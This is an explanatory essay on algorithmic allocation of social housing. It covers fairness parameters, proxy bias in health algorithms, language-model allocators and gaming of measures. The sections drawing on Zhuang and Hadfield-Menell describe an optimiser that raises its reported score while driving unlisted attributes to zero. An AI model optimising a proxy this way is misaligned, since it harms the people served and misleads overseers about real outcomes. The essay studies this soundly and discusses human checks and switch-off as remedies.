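If all four households in the example had α and β at 0.5, giving the homes to A and B would have a value of 18, against about 17.3 for giving them to D and A, so A and B would still get them. The choice would switch to D and A only if α and β added up to more than about 1.29, so asking for people's views on inequality does not guarantee that the worst off will get more.

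A dislike of inequality is what Ronald Dworkin calls an external preference, because it concerns what other people get. A council that refuses to count neighbours' hostility to A therefore needs to explain why it counts their wish for equality. A good explanation is that it asks residents, as citizens, to help choose a rule for everyone, and does not count their opinions as part of their own satisfaction. In that case, it should ask for their views before they know which homes are vacant, and use the answers to set one public value of ε.

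People may find it easier to judge results than to choose parameters. Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind ran an online investment game in which players started with unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund. The researchers trained a system to design a rule for dividing the proceeds, with the aim of winning a majority vote. Its rule partly made up for the unequal start, penalised players who contributed little, and beat rules that people had designed.

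Players in that game could experience a rule before voting on it, which is much harder with housing. Majority voting also disadvantages some applicants. If the four households voted between giving the homes to A and B and giving them to D and A, A and B would vote for the first option, D would vote for the second, and C would have no reason to vote. D would lose by two votes to one, as applicants with unusual needs often would.

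Whichever method a council uses, it can show residents how much the allocation depends on ε. The Green Book asks officials to report switching values, meaning how far an assumption would have to change before a different option became the better one. For the four households, the switching value of ε is 1.28. Residents can have a view on this without knowing what a social welfare function is, because it means that D gets H1 if a small gain to someone at 2 is worth more than about six times the same gain to someone at 8.

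## What an allocator does when the objective is incomplete

An objective can leave out something residents care about, such as how long they may stay in a home. The allocator then follows the council's formula exactly, and the harm comes from the omission. A different failure occurs when the council gives an instruction with several reasonable meanings, such as "allocate the homes fairly and efficiently". For the four households, this could mean housing A and B, who gain most, or D and A, who are worst off. Unless the council specifies which it means, the choice is left to the system.

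### How a score can rise while tenants lose

Suppose a landlord has 10 units of money to divide between giving tenants more space and giving them more security, such as longer tenancies. Each extra unit of either is worth less to tenants than the one before:

true value = √space + √security.

The landlord starts with 4 units on space and 6 on security. Its survey covered rooms but not tenancies, so the allocator's objective is √space alone.

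| Space | Security | Allocator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving the first unit raises the true value, because tenants had slightly too little space. Every later move lowers it. The allocator makes even the last move, which adds 0.16 to the score and lowers the true value by 0.84, the largest loss from any move. The landlord can then report that its score has risen from 2.00 to 3.16, although the true value for its tenants has fallen from 4.45 to 3.16.

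Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed this kind of failure in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that objective as far as resources allow.

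If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute it was not told about provably ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose its score counts space but not security. If any security were left, the machine could give up a little of it for more space and raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility falls below any given level. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and the second is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to satisfy the second condition, because the machine gives up more value and gains less with each further trade. In the landlord's case, security cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16.

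Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the true value eventually falls below its starting point.

Optimizing an incomplete objective can still improve the outcome. If the landlord's tenants cared three times as much about space as about security, the true value would be 3√space + √security. Putting everything into space would raise it from 8.45 to 9.49, close to the maximum of 10, which is reached with 9 units of space and 1 of security. The danger of omitting an attribute therefore depends on how much it matters and how low it can fall.

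The result also depends on how strongly the system optimises its objective. A housing officer who moved one unit from security to space and then stopped would have done some good with the same faulty objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises. A council that replaces officers with a program may therefore discover faults in an objective that had seemed to work for years.

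### Fixing what the objective omits

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to make the machine hold constant every attribute that the objective omits. With security fixed at 6, the allocator cannot move any of the original 10 units, so the true value for tenants stays at 4.45. If the landlord then receives 2 more units, the allocator adds them to space and the true value rises to 4.90. Every rise in the score is a real improvement, provided the objective correctly values the attributes it includes.

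The allocator has to protect things nobody has listed. A landlord can forbid it to shorten tenancies only if somebody has thought of tenancies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting unlisted things is hard in practice, and they describe research that instead tries to limit a machine's overall effect on the world. But an allocator that must change as little as possible would suit a council poorly, because allocating housing involves moving people.

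Their other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. At each check, the person tells the machine which attributes currently matter most for the resources they use. With space at 4 and security at 6, a small increase in space adds value at 0.25 per unit, against 0.20 for security, so counting only space is reasonable for the moment. At 5 and 5 the rates are equal, and the landlord should stop or add security to the objective. If the first check comes at 7 and 3, the true value has already fallen to 4.38, below where it started.

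Even with frequent checks, revision is guaranteed to help only if all the security the allocator takes away is converted into space. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of security for a tiny gain in space between two checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case, the only safe course is then to switch it off immediately. This is a realistic worry in housing, because an allocator that counts only space gives the same score to a lifetime tenancy and a one-month licence for the same flat. It may therefore issue the licence even though this gains no space.

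In the model, the machine reaches the best possible outcome when it uses both remedies. At each check, the person names the attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, and the machine trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. The person never has to describe all the attributes at once, but does have to know how much each is worth at the margin. A council could learn some of this by asking new tenants what they miss.

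Lettings are also harder to adjust than the allocations in the model. A landlord can move a unit of money back from space to security, but it can't easily take a flat back from B's family once they have moved in. Taking small steps in housing would mean letting flats in small batches, with time for problems to appear before the next batch.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

A well-known case of a wrong target comes from American healthcare. Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one that was typical of the industry. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that to measure how much care the patient needed.

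Cost is a plausible proxy for illness because sick people cost more on average, but it also depends on whether people get treatment. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and one sees specialists regularly while the other struggles to get an appointment. If their care costs $9,000 and $5,000 a year, an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern between racial groups. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the number of places is fixed, the algorithm excluded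 more than three-fifths of the Black patients who should have been in the programme.

Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could not have revealed the fault, because it might have predicted them very well. The researchers found the fault by comparing the score with evidence of illness, which is closer to what the health systems wanted to know. The damage was there from the first patient, because the proxy gave one group lower scores than another at the same level of illness, whereas in the landlord's case the damage built up as the system optimised harder.

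Housing bodies use similar proxies. A landlord that counts complaints to find dissatisfied tenants will miss those who fear eviction or don't speak the language well. Allegheny County's score predicts events such as emergency room visits and stays in a mental health unit, so it might understate the harm to people who avoid hospitals. The county could test this as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by taking people with equal scores and comparing their health on a direct measure.

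*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* describes a questionnaire that Los Angeles once used to score people's vulnerability. People who scored 8 or more got priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a caseworker. If a queue were ordered by that score alone, a hardship that the questionnaire did not ask about could not improve anyone's place in it.

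### Signs of an incomplete objective in housing

An omission can send a home to the wrong household. Suppose the council predicts the four households' satisfaction from a survey that covers rooms, heating and the street but not stairs. Most people in the survey who resemble D like large flats, so the model estimates that D scores 3 now and would score 4 in H1 and 8 in H2. The other predictions are those in the original table.

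The allocator gives H1 to A and H2 to D because this allocation has the highest predicted total, 26. The true total is 20, since D cannot get up to H2 and B's family stays in its overcrowded home. Housing A and B would have given a true total of 24, but the allocator can choose the worse allocation even when everyone fills in the form truthfully.

D would probably refuse the flat, and the council would learn something from the refusal that it could not learn from its score. A council should question its objective if predicted satisfaction rises while more applicants refuse offers, or more tenants complain or ask to move soon after arriving. If the average prediction rises from 7.2 to 7.8 in a year while refusals rise from 20 to 30 per cent, either the predictions are wrong or applicants care about something the score leaves out.

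Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. Refusals may rise because the council has stopped penalising them, and complaints may rise because a new website makes complaining easier. Tenants may leave early because they have found work elsewhere. Checking which homes and applicants account for the change can help identify the cause. If wheelchair users refuse upper-floor flats much more often than other applicants do, the allocator is probably failing to account for accessibility.

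Steady rates of acceptance and early move-outs are weak evidence that homes suit their tenants. Applicants under Miami's rule have a strong reason to accept homes that suit them badly, and tenants with nowhere else to go can't move out early.

Adding refusals to the objective so that the allocator reduces them directly could make matters worse, because the easiest way to avoid refusals is to offer homes to people too desperate to refuse. The allocator would then steer bad flats towards people in A's position, and staff could no longer rely on the refusal rate as a warning. The signs are more useful if staff monitor them and the allocator does not optimise them.

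### Instructions that leave the choice to a language model

Someone has to write a formula for a conventional program, and other people can check that formula for omissions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take instructions in ordinary sentences instead. An official can ask one to be fair and efficient without saying how much efficiency to give up for fairness, and it will still produce an allocation.

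*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models allocate work when the prompt tells them to do it "fairly and efficiently" but gives no weights for the two goals. Each model played the mayor of a small town and gave out jobs one at a time to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of differing ability. The jobs were maths problems and questions that take several steps to answer. A worker earned a commission for each job it received, whether or not it succeeded. After every job, the mayor saw each worker's record and a measure of inequality. The study included 63 simulations of 50 jobs each.

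The paper measures fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness is 1 if all workers get the same number of jobs, and close to 0 if one worker gets nearly all of them. Efficiency is the number of jobs completed successfully divided by the computing cost. The overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

They also tested simple rules. One always gives the next job to the worker who has had the fewest, and breaks ties in favour of the worker with the best returns. Another chooses only among the workers with the best returns so far.

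| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest jobs so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The overall scores differ a little from the product of the two columns, presumably because they are averages over many simulations.)

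Both rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Being good at conversation did not help. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first on a popular chatbot ranking but came 13th and 19th here.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, meaning that they put the group's output ahead of equality. All 20 models spread the jobs less evenly than random choice. But an allocator that maximized only output could have reached an efficiency of 122, and no model reached 70. Much of the inequality therefore added very little output, which suggests that the models often picked workers badly, whatever their objective.

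The mayor's use of test marks also supports this reading. Before the first job, the mayor saw each worker's marks on general tests. The correlation between these marks and the number of jobs a worker received was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. Shi and colleagues argue that the weaker allocators relied too much on the marks and too little on the workers' actual results. A housing officer who still relies on an applicant's first assessment after a year of contrary evidence makes a similar mistake.

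Small changes to the prompt altered who got the work. When Shi and colleagues limited models to one sentence of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. They interpret such results as a shift towards efficiency, but Hunyuan-TurboS became less fair and also less efficient, with its efficiency falling from 69 to 47. In a separate test on ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, while cutting average efficiency by about 6 points.

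A council should be careful about applying these scores to housing. The benchmark measures welfare by the number of jobs a worker receives, so no worker needs a job more than another or prefers one kind to another. Multiplying fairness by efficiency is also a design choice. If the score squared efficiency, the best-returns rule would come first by a wide margin, and Hunyuan-TurboS would beat the rule that favours workers with the fewest jobs. The mayors were not told the scoring formula. The models date from March to September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

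The evidence shows that "fairly and efficiently" is too vague to determine an allocation. Twenty models given the same words divided the work very differently, with fairness ranging from 0.42 to 0.64. A council that used one of them would adopt the weights that model gives to fairness and efficiency without knowing what they were.

### How the question changes the answer

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that the idea of fairness a model seems to follow depends on how one asks. This makes it harder for a council to choose a model by its idea of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten small problems from an earlier study of human choices, in which someone has to divide a few goods, sometimes with money, among people who value them differently. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

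People often chose the division that made everyone equally well off by their own valuation, but the models rarely did. In one problem, 33 per cent of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. In another problem, 55 per cent of people used a small sum of money to even out the division, while GPT-4o did so 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2 per cent.

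Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models a list of four or five divisions to choose from. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70 per cent of the time overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never did.

GPT-4o and Claude probably behaved this way because producing an equal division takes more calculation than recognising one. Their explanations showed that they tended to assign goods one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly, and that they often made mistakes when comparing numbers. Changing the order of the people or the goods also changed their answers. An official who asked GPT-4o for an allocation might therefore get an unequal one, and the same model might then rate an equal one as fairer.

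Human answers are not necessarily the correct ones. Hosseini and Khanna give an example in which two people share three goods. The perfectly equal division leaves one good unused and is worth 35 to each person. Another division also leaves one good unused but is worth 45 to one person and 40 to the other, so both do better. A model that avoids the equal division here makes a reasonable choice. But the model's choice changes with the form of the question, which should worry a council.

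Newer models have not clearly moved closer to people's judgements. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing a pirates' treasure. Each participant saw a share of the treasure and either said whether it was acceptable or decided whether to swap it for somebody else's. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, gave the same answer as the matching person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. Each question had only two possible answers, so random answers would match about half the time, although people also disagree with one another.

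The models were generally stricter than people about what counts as a fair share. They accepted swaps that helped both sides more readily than people did, but almost never accepted one that helped another pirate at their own expense, as people sometimes did. In the three models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined, the standard of fairness depended mainly on the question. The models compared a share with an equal fraction of the treasure or with the other shares when asked whether it was acceptable, but considered their own payoff when offered a swap.

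The models in this study judged their own share instead of allocating goods among others, so the study is only indirect evidence about allocators. It suggests that a council can't fix the problem just by waiting for a more capable model. Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human judgements, but this did not solve the problem. Both models mostly learned to give the most common answer, which would be little use with an applicant in an unusual situation.

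### Language models that write the objective

A council could instead ask a language model to turn a policy into a formula and let a conventional program allocate the homes. Staff can then read the formula, which is an advantage over having a model decide each case. But the language model still has to interpret the council's request.

Suppose a councillor asks for an objective that gives priority to "families and disabled people". In the four-household example, B is a family and D is disabled. The program multiplies each household's gain by a weight and maximises the sum. At least three sets of weights would fit the request.

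| Reading of the request | Weights for A, B, C, D | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only households that belong to both groups | 0, 0, 0, 0 | All twelve allocations tie |
| Count a household once for each group it belongs to | 0, 1, 0, 1 | H1 to D, H2 to B |
| Count everybody once, and the two groups double | 1, 2, 1, 2 | H2 to B, with A and D tied for H1 |

The second reading leaves A in the shelter, because the councillor did not mention homeless people and the formula gives A's gain no weight. The councillor may not have intended this, but it follows from a natural translation of the request.

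*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studied requests of this kind using data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers weekly recorded health messages. Health workers can phone only some of the women to encourage them to listen. In the simulations, a program chose 210 of 2,100 women to phone each week for 12 weeks. Its usual objective counted the weeks in which women listened to many messages. Google's Gemini Pro wrote new objectives as computer code in response to requests such as prioritizing women with low incomes and older women.

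In an earlier design, the language model wrote several formulas and chose one itself. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes chose a formula that strongly favoured one of the two groups. Sometimes it rejected a formula that would have served one group better without serving the other worse. When the request mentioned only low income, its choices also disadvantaged highly educated women, because income and education are related in the data. A health worker would not learn this from the request or, probably, from the code.

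Verma and colleagues therefore took the final choice away from the language model. In their version, the model writes 20 candidate formulas, and a separate program simulates each one and scores how well it serves each part of the request. The user chooses whether to combine these scores by taking their sum, their product or the lowest one. A council can use the same rules to combine households' scores.

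The user can also ask that benefits to groups not mentioned in the request change as little as possible. This table compares asking the language model for that in words with having the separate program score it. The gain is the sum of the percentage changes for the groups in the request, and a lower shift means fewer side effects.

| Who chooses the formula | Told to avoid side effects? | Gain to groups in the request | Unintended shift |
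|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| Separate program | No | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| Separate program | Yes | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Adding the request in words eliminated the gain to the groups meant to benefit and barely reduced the side effects. Scoring the side effects separately cut them by about two-thirds without reducing the gain. Given the margins of error, the increase from 13.1 to 15.4 may be due to chance, but the difference from the language model's own choices is much too large to be explained that way.

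The method also tolerates some error in the scores. If every estimated score lies between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, the chosen formula's combined score falls below the best candidate's by at most a fraction 1 − α², or 19 per cent when α is 0.9. The guarantee covers only the candidates the language model wrote and the aims the program scored.

The results come from a simulation. Its most important input was how much a call from a health worker helps, and the researchers generated this partly artificially because health workers had made too few calls for a reliable estimate. The study is good evidence that a separate check makes a formula match a request more closely, but not that more mothers would listen.

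The user also has to say which side effects matter, and the program can check only what the data record, in this case income, education and age. A council could use the method to stop a new priority for families from taking homes away from older applicants, but it could not protect wheelchair users this way if its records did not identify them.

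## When applicants and agencies game the measure

Applicants may gain a home by lying if their answers help decide who gets one, whereas tenants gain nothing by lying in an anonymous survey. Suppose the council in the four-household example asks each household to rate its present home and predict its satisfaction with H1 and H2, then chooses the allocation with the largest total gain. C finds out how this works, rates its comfortable flat at 3 instead of 7, and predicts 9 for H1 instead of 8. Everyone else answers honestly.

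| Household | Reported gain from H1 | Reported gain from H2 | True gain from H1 | True gain from H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The largest reported total, 10 points, now comes from giving H1 to C and H2 to B, which leaves A in the shelter. The true gain is 5 points, compared with 8 if A and B had got the homes. A follow-up survey could make the mistake look like a success. If C honestly rates H1 at 8 after moving in, the council's records will show a rise from 3 to 8, a larger rise than B's.

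C could have got one of the homes by lying only about their current flat. Leximin, which gives priority to the worst off, doesn't solve the problem either. With C's false answers, it gives H1 to D and H2 to C, and A again stays in the shelter.

If other applicants catch on, they may all rate their present home at 0 and the home they want at 10. The council then cannot use the scores to tell a shelter from a comfortable flat, and any household that still answers honestly gets lower priority. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. It can happen even if the council's objective includes everything residents care about.

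### Rules that make honesty safe

An allocation rule is strategy-proof if no applicant can get a better result by misstating what they want, whatever the other applicants do. The simplest such rule is a way of taking turns that economists call serial dictatorship:

1. The council puts the households in order, either by lottery or by a fixed rule such as the date of application.
2. The first household takes the home it likes best, or declines them all.
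3. The next household chooses from the homes that remain, and so on until there are no homes or no households left.

A household's choice doesn't affect its place in the order or which homes are left when its turn comes. If it pretends to prefer a different home, it gets a home it likes less. C would gain nothing from its false scores, because it prefers either new home to its present flat whether it rates that flat at 3 or 7.

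But the rule uses only rankings, so it ignores how strongly anyone feels. The four households can take turns in 24 orders. Suppose D always declines H2, and C takes H1 if both homes are free. A and C then each get a home in 13 of the 24 orders, although A is in a shelter and C is comfortable. The total gain averages 5.5 points across the orders, only slightly better than the 5 points that resulted from C's lie.

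The council could improve on this by putting households with greater needs first. But applicants would then have a reason to exaggerate whatever determines the order. Waiting times partly show how strong people's preferences are, but waiting is hardest for people in A's position.

### Boston's first-choice figure

A council that collects rankings might report the share of applicants who got their first choice as a measure of satisfaction. In Boston's public schools, between 77 and 86 per cent of the children entering kindergarten, sixth grade and ninth grade in 2001-02 got the school their family had listed first. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) examined what that figure meant.

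Families could list up to five schools. The assignment program began by considering only first choices. If too many families had listed a school first, the program gave out its places in order of priority, favouring children who had a sibling at the school or lived nearby, and used lottery numbers to break ties. These assignments were final. The program then considered second choices for any places left over, then third choices, and so on. A child who missed their first choice could therefore find their second already full of children who had listed it first, even if some of those children had lower priority there.

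To see how this affects the figure, suppose three families all want school X most, then Y, then Z. Each school has one place and gives priority to family 1, then family 2, then family 3.

| Lists submitted | Family 1 gets | Family 2 gets | Family 3 gets | Share with "first choice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | X | Y | Z | 33% |
| Family 3 lists Y first | X | Z | Y | 67% |
| Family 2 lists Y first and family 3 lists Z first | X | Y | Z | 100% |

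In the last row, every child goes to the same school as in the first, but the reported figure is three times as high. In the middle row, family 2 ends up at its least preferred school because it told the truth.

Boston's school guide told parents they would have a better chance of getting their "first choice" if they chose a less popular school. A parents' group similarly suggested ranking an undersubscribed school first, or gambling on a popular school and ranking a safe one second.

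Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could not observe what families wanted, so they looked for signs of strategy in the families' ranked lists. The Lyndon, an elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 families but the second choice of only 45. At the Quincy, which had 112 places, the numbers were 187 and 35. First choices alone filled both schools, so ranking either one second was pointless, and many families evidently knew this. When the economists asked school staff whether every family near the Lyndon listed it first, the staff said of course not, since nobody could get in without priority.

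Other families did not know this, or did not act on it. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 chose as their top two schools ones that each had more first-choice applicants than places, so their second choice was wasted. Of these students, 782 got no place at any school on their list. At least 63 of them would have got a place at a listed school if they had left out their second choice. That is a small number, but it counts only the harm from one mistake that researchers can identify without knowing a family's preferences, so the total was probably much larger.

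### What replaced the Boston mechanism

In July 2005, Boston's School Committee voted to adopt a strategy-proof method called deferred acceptance. The program still starts with first choices, but it holds places only provisionally. A child who doesn't get into one school moves on to the next on their list, and can displace a child with lower priority who holds a place there. In the invented example, family 3 would gain nothing by listing Y first, because family 2 would take that place after failing to get X. If every school uses the same priority order, the result is the same as taking turns in that order.

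The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that the new method would let families list their true choices safely and reduce the harm to parents who did not strategise well. A community taskforce had earlier recommended a different strategy-proof method, in which families could in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Payzant worried that a priority based on having a sibling at a school should perhaps not be tradable.

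The share of children who get their stated first choice would have been a poor guide to this decision. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated from lists families had already submitted that 77.9 per cent of elementary school children would get their stated first choice under the old mechanism and 73.7 per cent under deferred acceptance. An official whose performance review depended on that share would have had a reason to keep the old mechanism. The share might fall further once families began to list popular schools honestly, even if more of them got schools they wanted.

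One advantage of the old mechanism is that a family can show how badly it wants a place at a popular school by gambling on it, which it can't do with an honest ranking. But a family's willingness to gamble also depends on what happens if it loses. In a school-choice model where no student has priority over another, Akbarpour, Kapor and colleagues (2022) link a preference for a manipulable mechanism to having an outside option. Housing applicants differ greatly in their outside options. C can gamble on the better home because losing means staying in a comfortable flat, while A has to play safe.

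A housing authority should therefore be wary of quoting the share of applicants who got their first choice if its rules reward people for naming a home they are likely to get instead of the one they most want. The first-choice shares that Waldinger reported for Cambridge are less vulnerable to this problem, because he did not assume that applicants' choices showed their true preferences.

### Coaching on vulnerability questionnaires

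Los Angeles used a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) to score homeless people from 0 to 17, based on their answers about matters such as disabilities and where they had lived. The cutoff for permanent supportive housing is 8. According to Tang and colleagues, a score from 4 to 7 leads to a recommendation for a short-term rent subsidy, and anyone below 4 is eligible only for other services. Case managers make the final match, but one extra point can move somebody from a temporary subsidy to priority for a permanent home.

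Case managers want their clients to get homes, so they have a reason to coach them. San Francisco, which introduced a similar questionnaire, did not tell the staff who asked the questions how it weighted the answers. A former head of its homelessness department explained that case managers might otherwise game the system to get their clients to the top of the list. The department later acknowledged that coaching could occur and attributed it to staff caring about the people they serve, but did not say how common it was.

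Keeping the weights secret is a weak defence against gaming. Campaigners in San Francisco eventually obtained the weights through a public records request. Secrecy also makes it hard for applicants to challenge their scores, or for anyone to notice that the formula omits something important.

Coaching can also make answers more accurate. The questions cover subjects such as addiction and sexual violence, and some people would rather skip them than discuss these experiences with a stranger. A case manager who persuades a client to answer fully may be correcting a score that was too low. But as in Boston, people with good advice do better than people without it, which is unfair if another client with the same history has nobody to explain what the questionnaire is for.

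OrgCode, the firm that developed the VI-SPDAT, called for alternatives to it in 2020. Tang and colleagues propose a policy that is partly protected against false answers, because its success is measured by whether later service records show people returning to homelessness. But the policy still uses questionnaire answers to predict who will benefit from each kind of housing. If applicants learned which answers led to a supported flat, the predictions would become less accurate.

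### How agencies can improve a score on paper

An agency can raise its satisfaction score without housing anyone better. Suppose a fifth of a landlord's tenants have an unresolved complaint, and 30 per cent of those tenants are satisfied, compared with 80 per cent of the others. Overall, 70 per cent of tenants are satisfied. If the landlord leaves tenants with unresolved complaints out of the survey, supposedly to avoid bothering them at a bad time, it can report 80 per cent.

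An agency could raise its satisfaction score by surveying people just after they move in, before the pleasure of a new home fades, or by switching from online to telephone surveys, which tend to produce higher scores. Each decision can have an innocent explanation, so an outsider who sees only the final percentage will struggle to detect manipulation.

*Happiness and public policies* (2022) treats governments manipulating a national happiness index as a more important problem than individuals giving false answers. This is plausible for a national survey, where one person's answer changes almost nothing and the government controls the method. Housing applicants have a much stronger motive to lie, because one answer can decide their case. A council that allocates homes by satisfaction scores therefore has to guard against false answers from applicants as well as manipulation by officials.

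### Should happiness be an official target?

The economists Frey and Stutzer (2008) argue in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* that governments should not try to maximise total happiness through direct policy interventions. In related work, they object that this approach neglects incentives and political institutions, and treats citizens as mere "metric stations". They think happiness research should instead help improve the processes through which people express their preferences.

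The incentive argument is that a happiness figure is informative while nobody has much to gain from changing it, but once it determines policy, governments have a reason to manipulate it and citizens have a reason to answer strategically. A false figure can also do more damage the more directly it determines policy. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that governments have many ways to manipulate the figure, and that citizens will benefit from happiness research only if political parties compete. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) adds that evidence is less open to manipulation if it has to survive public debate before it affects a decision.

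In *A Happy Choice*, the economists Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard (2019) defend wellbeing as the goal of government. They concede that people can lie about their life satisfaction and that survey designers can easily manipulate the results, but argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful. They point to the quality-adjusted life year, which health services adopted despite its flaws and improved over decades as people challenged it. In their view, it still made decisions about new treatments more rational, because supporters of a treatment had to show that it worked.

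Frijters and colleagues also cite evidence that wellbeing is among the strongest predictors of votes for the governing party. If so, a government has a reason to actually make people happier, since a flattering index will not change how voters feel. A social landlord has less reason to do so, because its tenants usually can't vote it out or easily move elsewhere.

The comparison with health supports a narrower conclusion than the one Frijters and colleagues draw. The early surveys behind quality-adjusted life years asked people to rate hypothetical states of health. Respondents were not rating their own condition to get treatment, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The success of that measure is evidence that surveys can guide the allocation of scarce goods, but it doesn't show that applicants will answer honestly when their answers affect their own place in the queue.

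Public debate, Stutzer's alternative, has limits in housing too. Residents can debate which kinds of household should come first, but they cannot debate every vacant flat, so the council still needs a rule for individual cases.

### Separating the survey from the applicant's case

The practical answer is to estimate gains from surveys that do not affect the respondent's own case. A council could survey people who have moved and comparable people who have not, promise that no housing officer will see their individual answers, and estimate the average gain for each type of household and home. It would then use these averages to estimate current applicants' gains, based on facts that staff can check, such as overcrowding, wheelchair use or a stay in a shelter.

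C's false answers would then have no effect. Officers would find that C lives in a flat with enough space, and they would estimate from past surveys that such households gain about one point from a move. A former applicant could still lie in the survey, perhaps to help others like them, but if one person in a group of 500 exaggerates their gain by 5 points, the group's average rises by only 0.01. In a group of five it would rise by one point, so the groups need to be large.

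People can also change their circumstances to gain priority. A family might take in a relative to count as overcrowded, or someone might stay in a shelter longer than necessary to keep their place. This is harder than giving a false score, and staff can sometimes detect it, but it can make people worse off while they wait. The council should avoid criteria that reward people for staying in bad conditions when they could safely leave.

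Group averages also miss individual differences. Two wheelchair users in identical flats get the same estimate, even if one has a brother downstairs who helps her every day and the other has nobody. The council can recover some of this information by letting applicants choose. It could rank households by their largest estimated gain and let them choose in that order. If the estimates match the original table, A and B come first, A takes H1, and B takes H2. Neither has a reason to lie about which home it prefers, because its choice cannot change its place in the order.

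Taking turns does not always produce the highest total gain, since a household may choose a home that would have helped somebody else more. A council that wants to put the worst off first could let D choose before A and B. Either way, the council should base the order on facts and past surveys, and ask current applicants only which of the available homes they want.

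## Limits, trials and monitoring

In the four-household example, D uses a wheelchair and H1 is the accessible flat. If the council reserves H1 for D, the best total falls from 24 to 22. D gets H1, B gets H2, and A stays in the shelter. The council may still be right to reserve the flat, but it should know how much the rule lowers the total and which households are worse off as a result.

### Which rules belong outside the score

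A council can decide whether a requirement should be a constraint or part of the score by asking whether it would ever give up that requirement for large enough gains elsewhere. It might accept fewer balconies in return for better heating, so both belong in the score. It should not offer people homes they cannot enter, however satisfied that makes everyone else, so accessibility should be a constraint.

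A program can check some constraints home by home. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Newham (24 020 053)* records that Newham has separate accessibility categories for step-free and general housing. Under Newham Council's *Housing placement policy*, officers consider whether a homeless household could afford a home without going short of food, clothing or heating, as well as the journey to work, school and medical care. Affordability is a natural minimum standard. Travel time could have an upper limit and also count in the score, since shorter journeys are better even within the limit.

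The law sets other constraints. In England, the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to give "reasonable preference" to several groups, including homeless people, people in overcrowded homes and people who need to move because of a disability. A, B and D each belong to one of these groups, and C belongs to none. The law therefore favours those three over C, but it does not settle which of them should go without.

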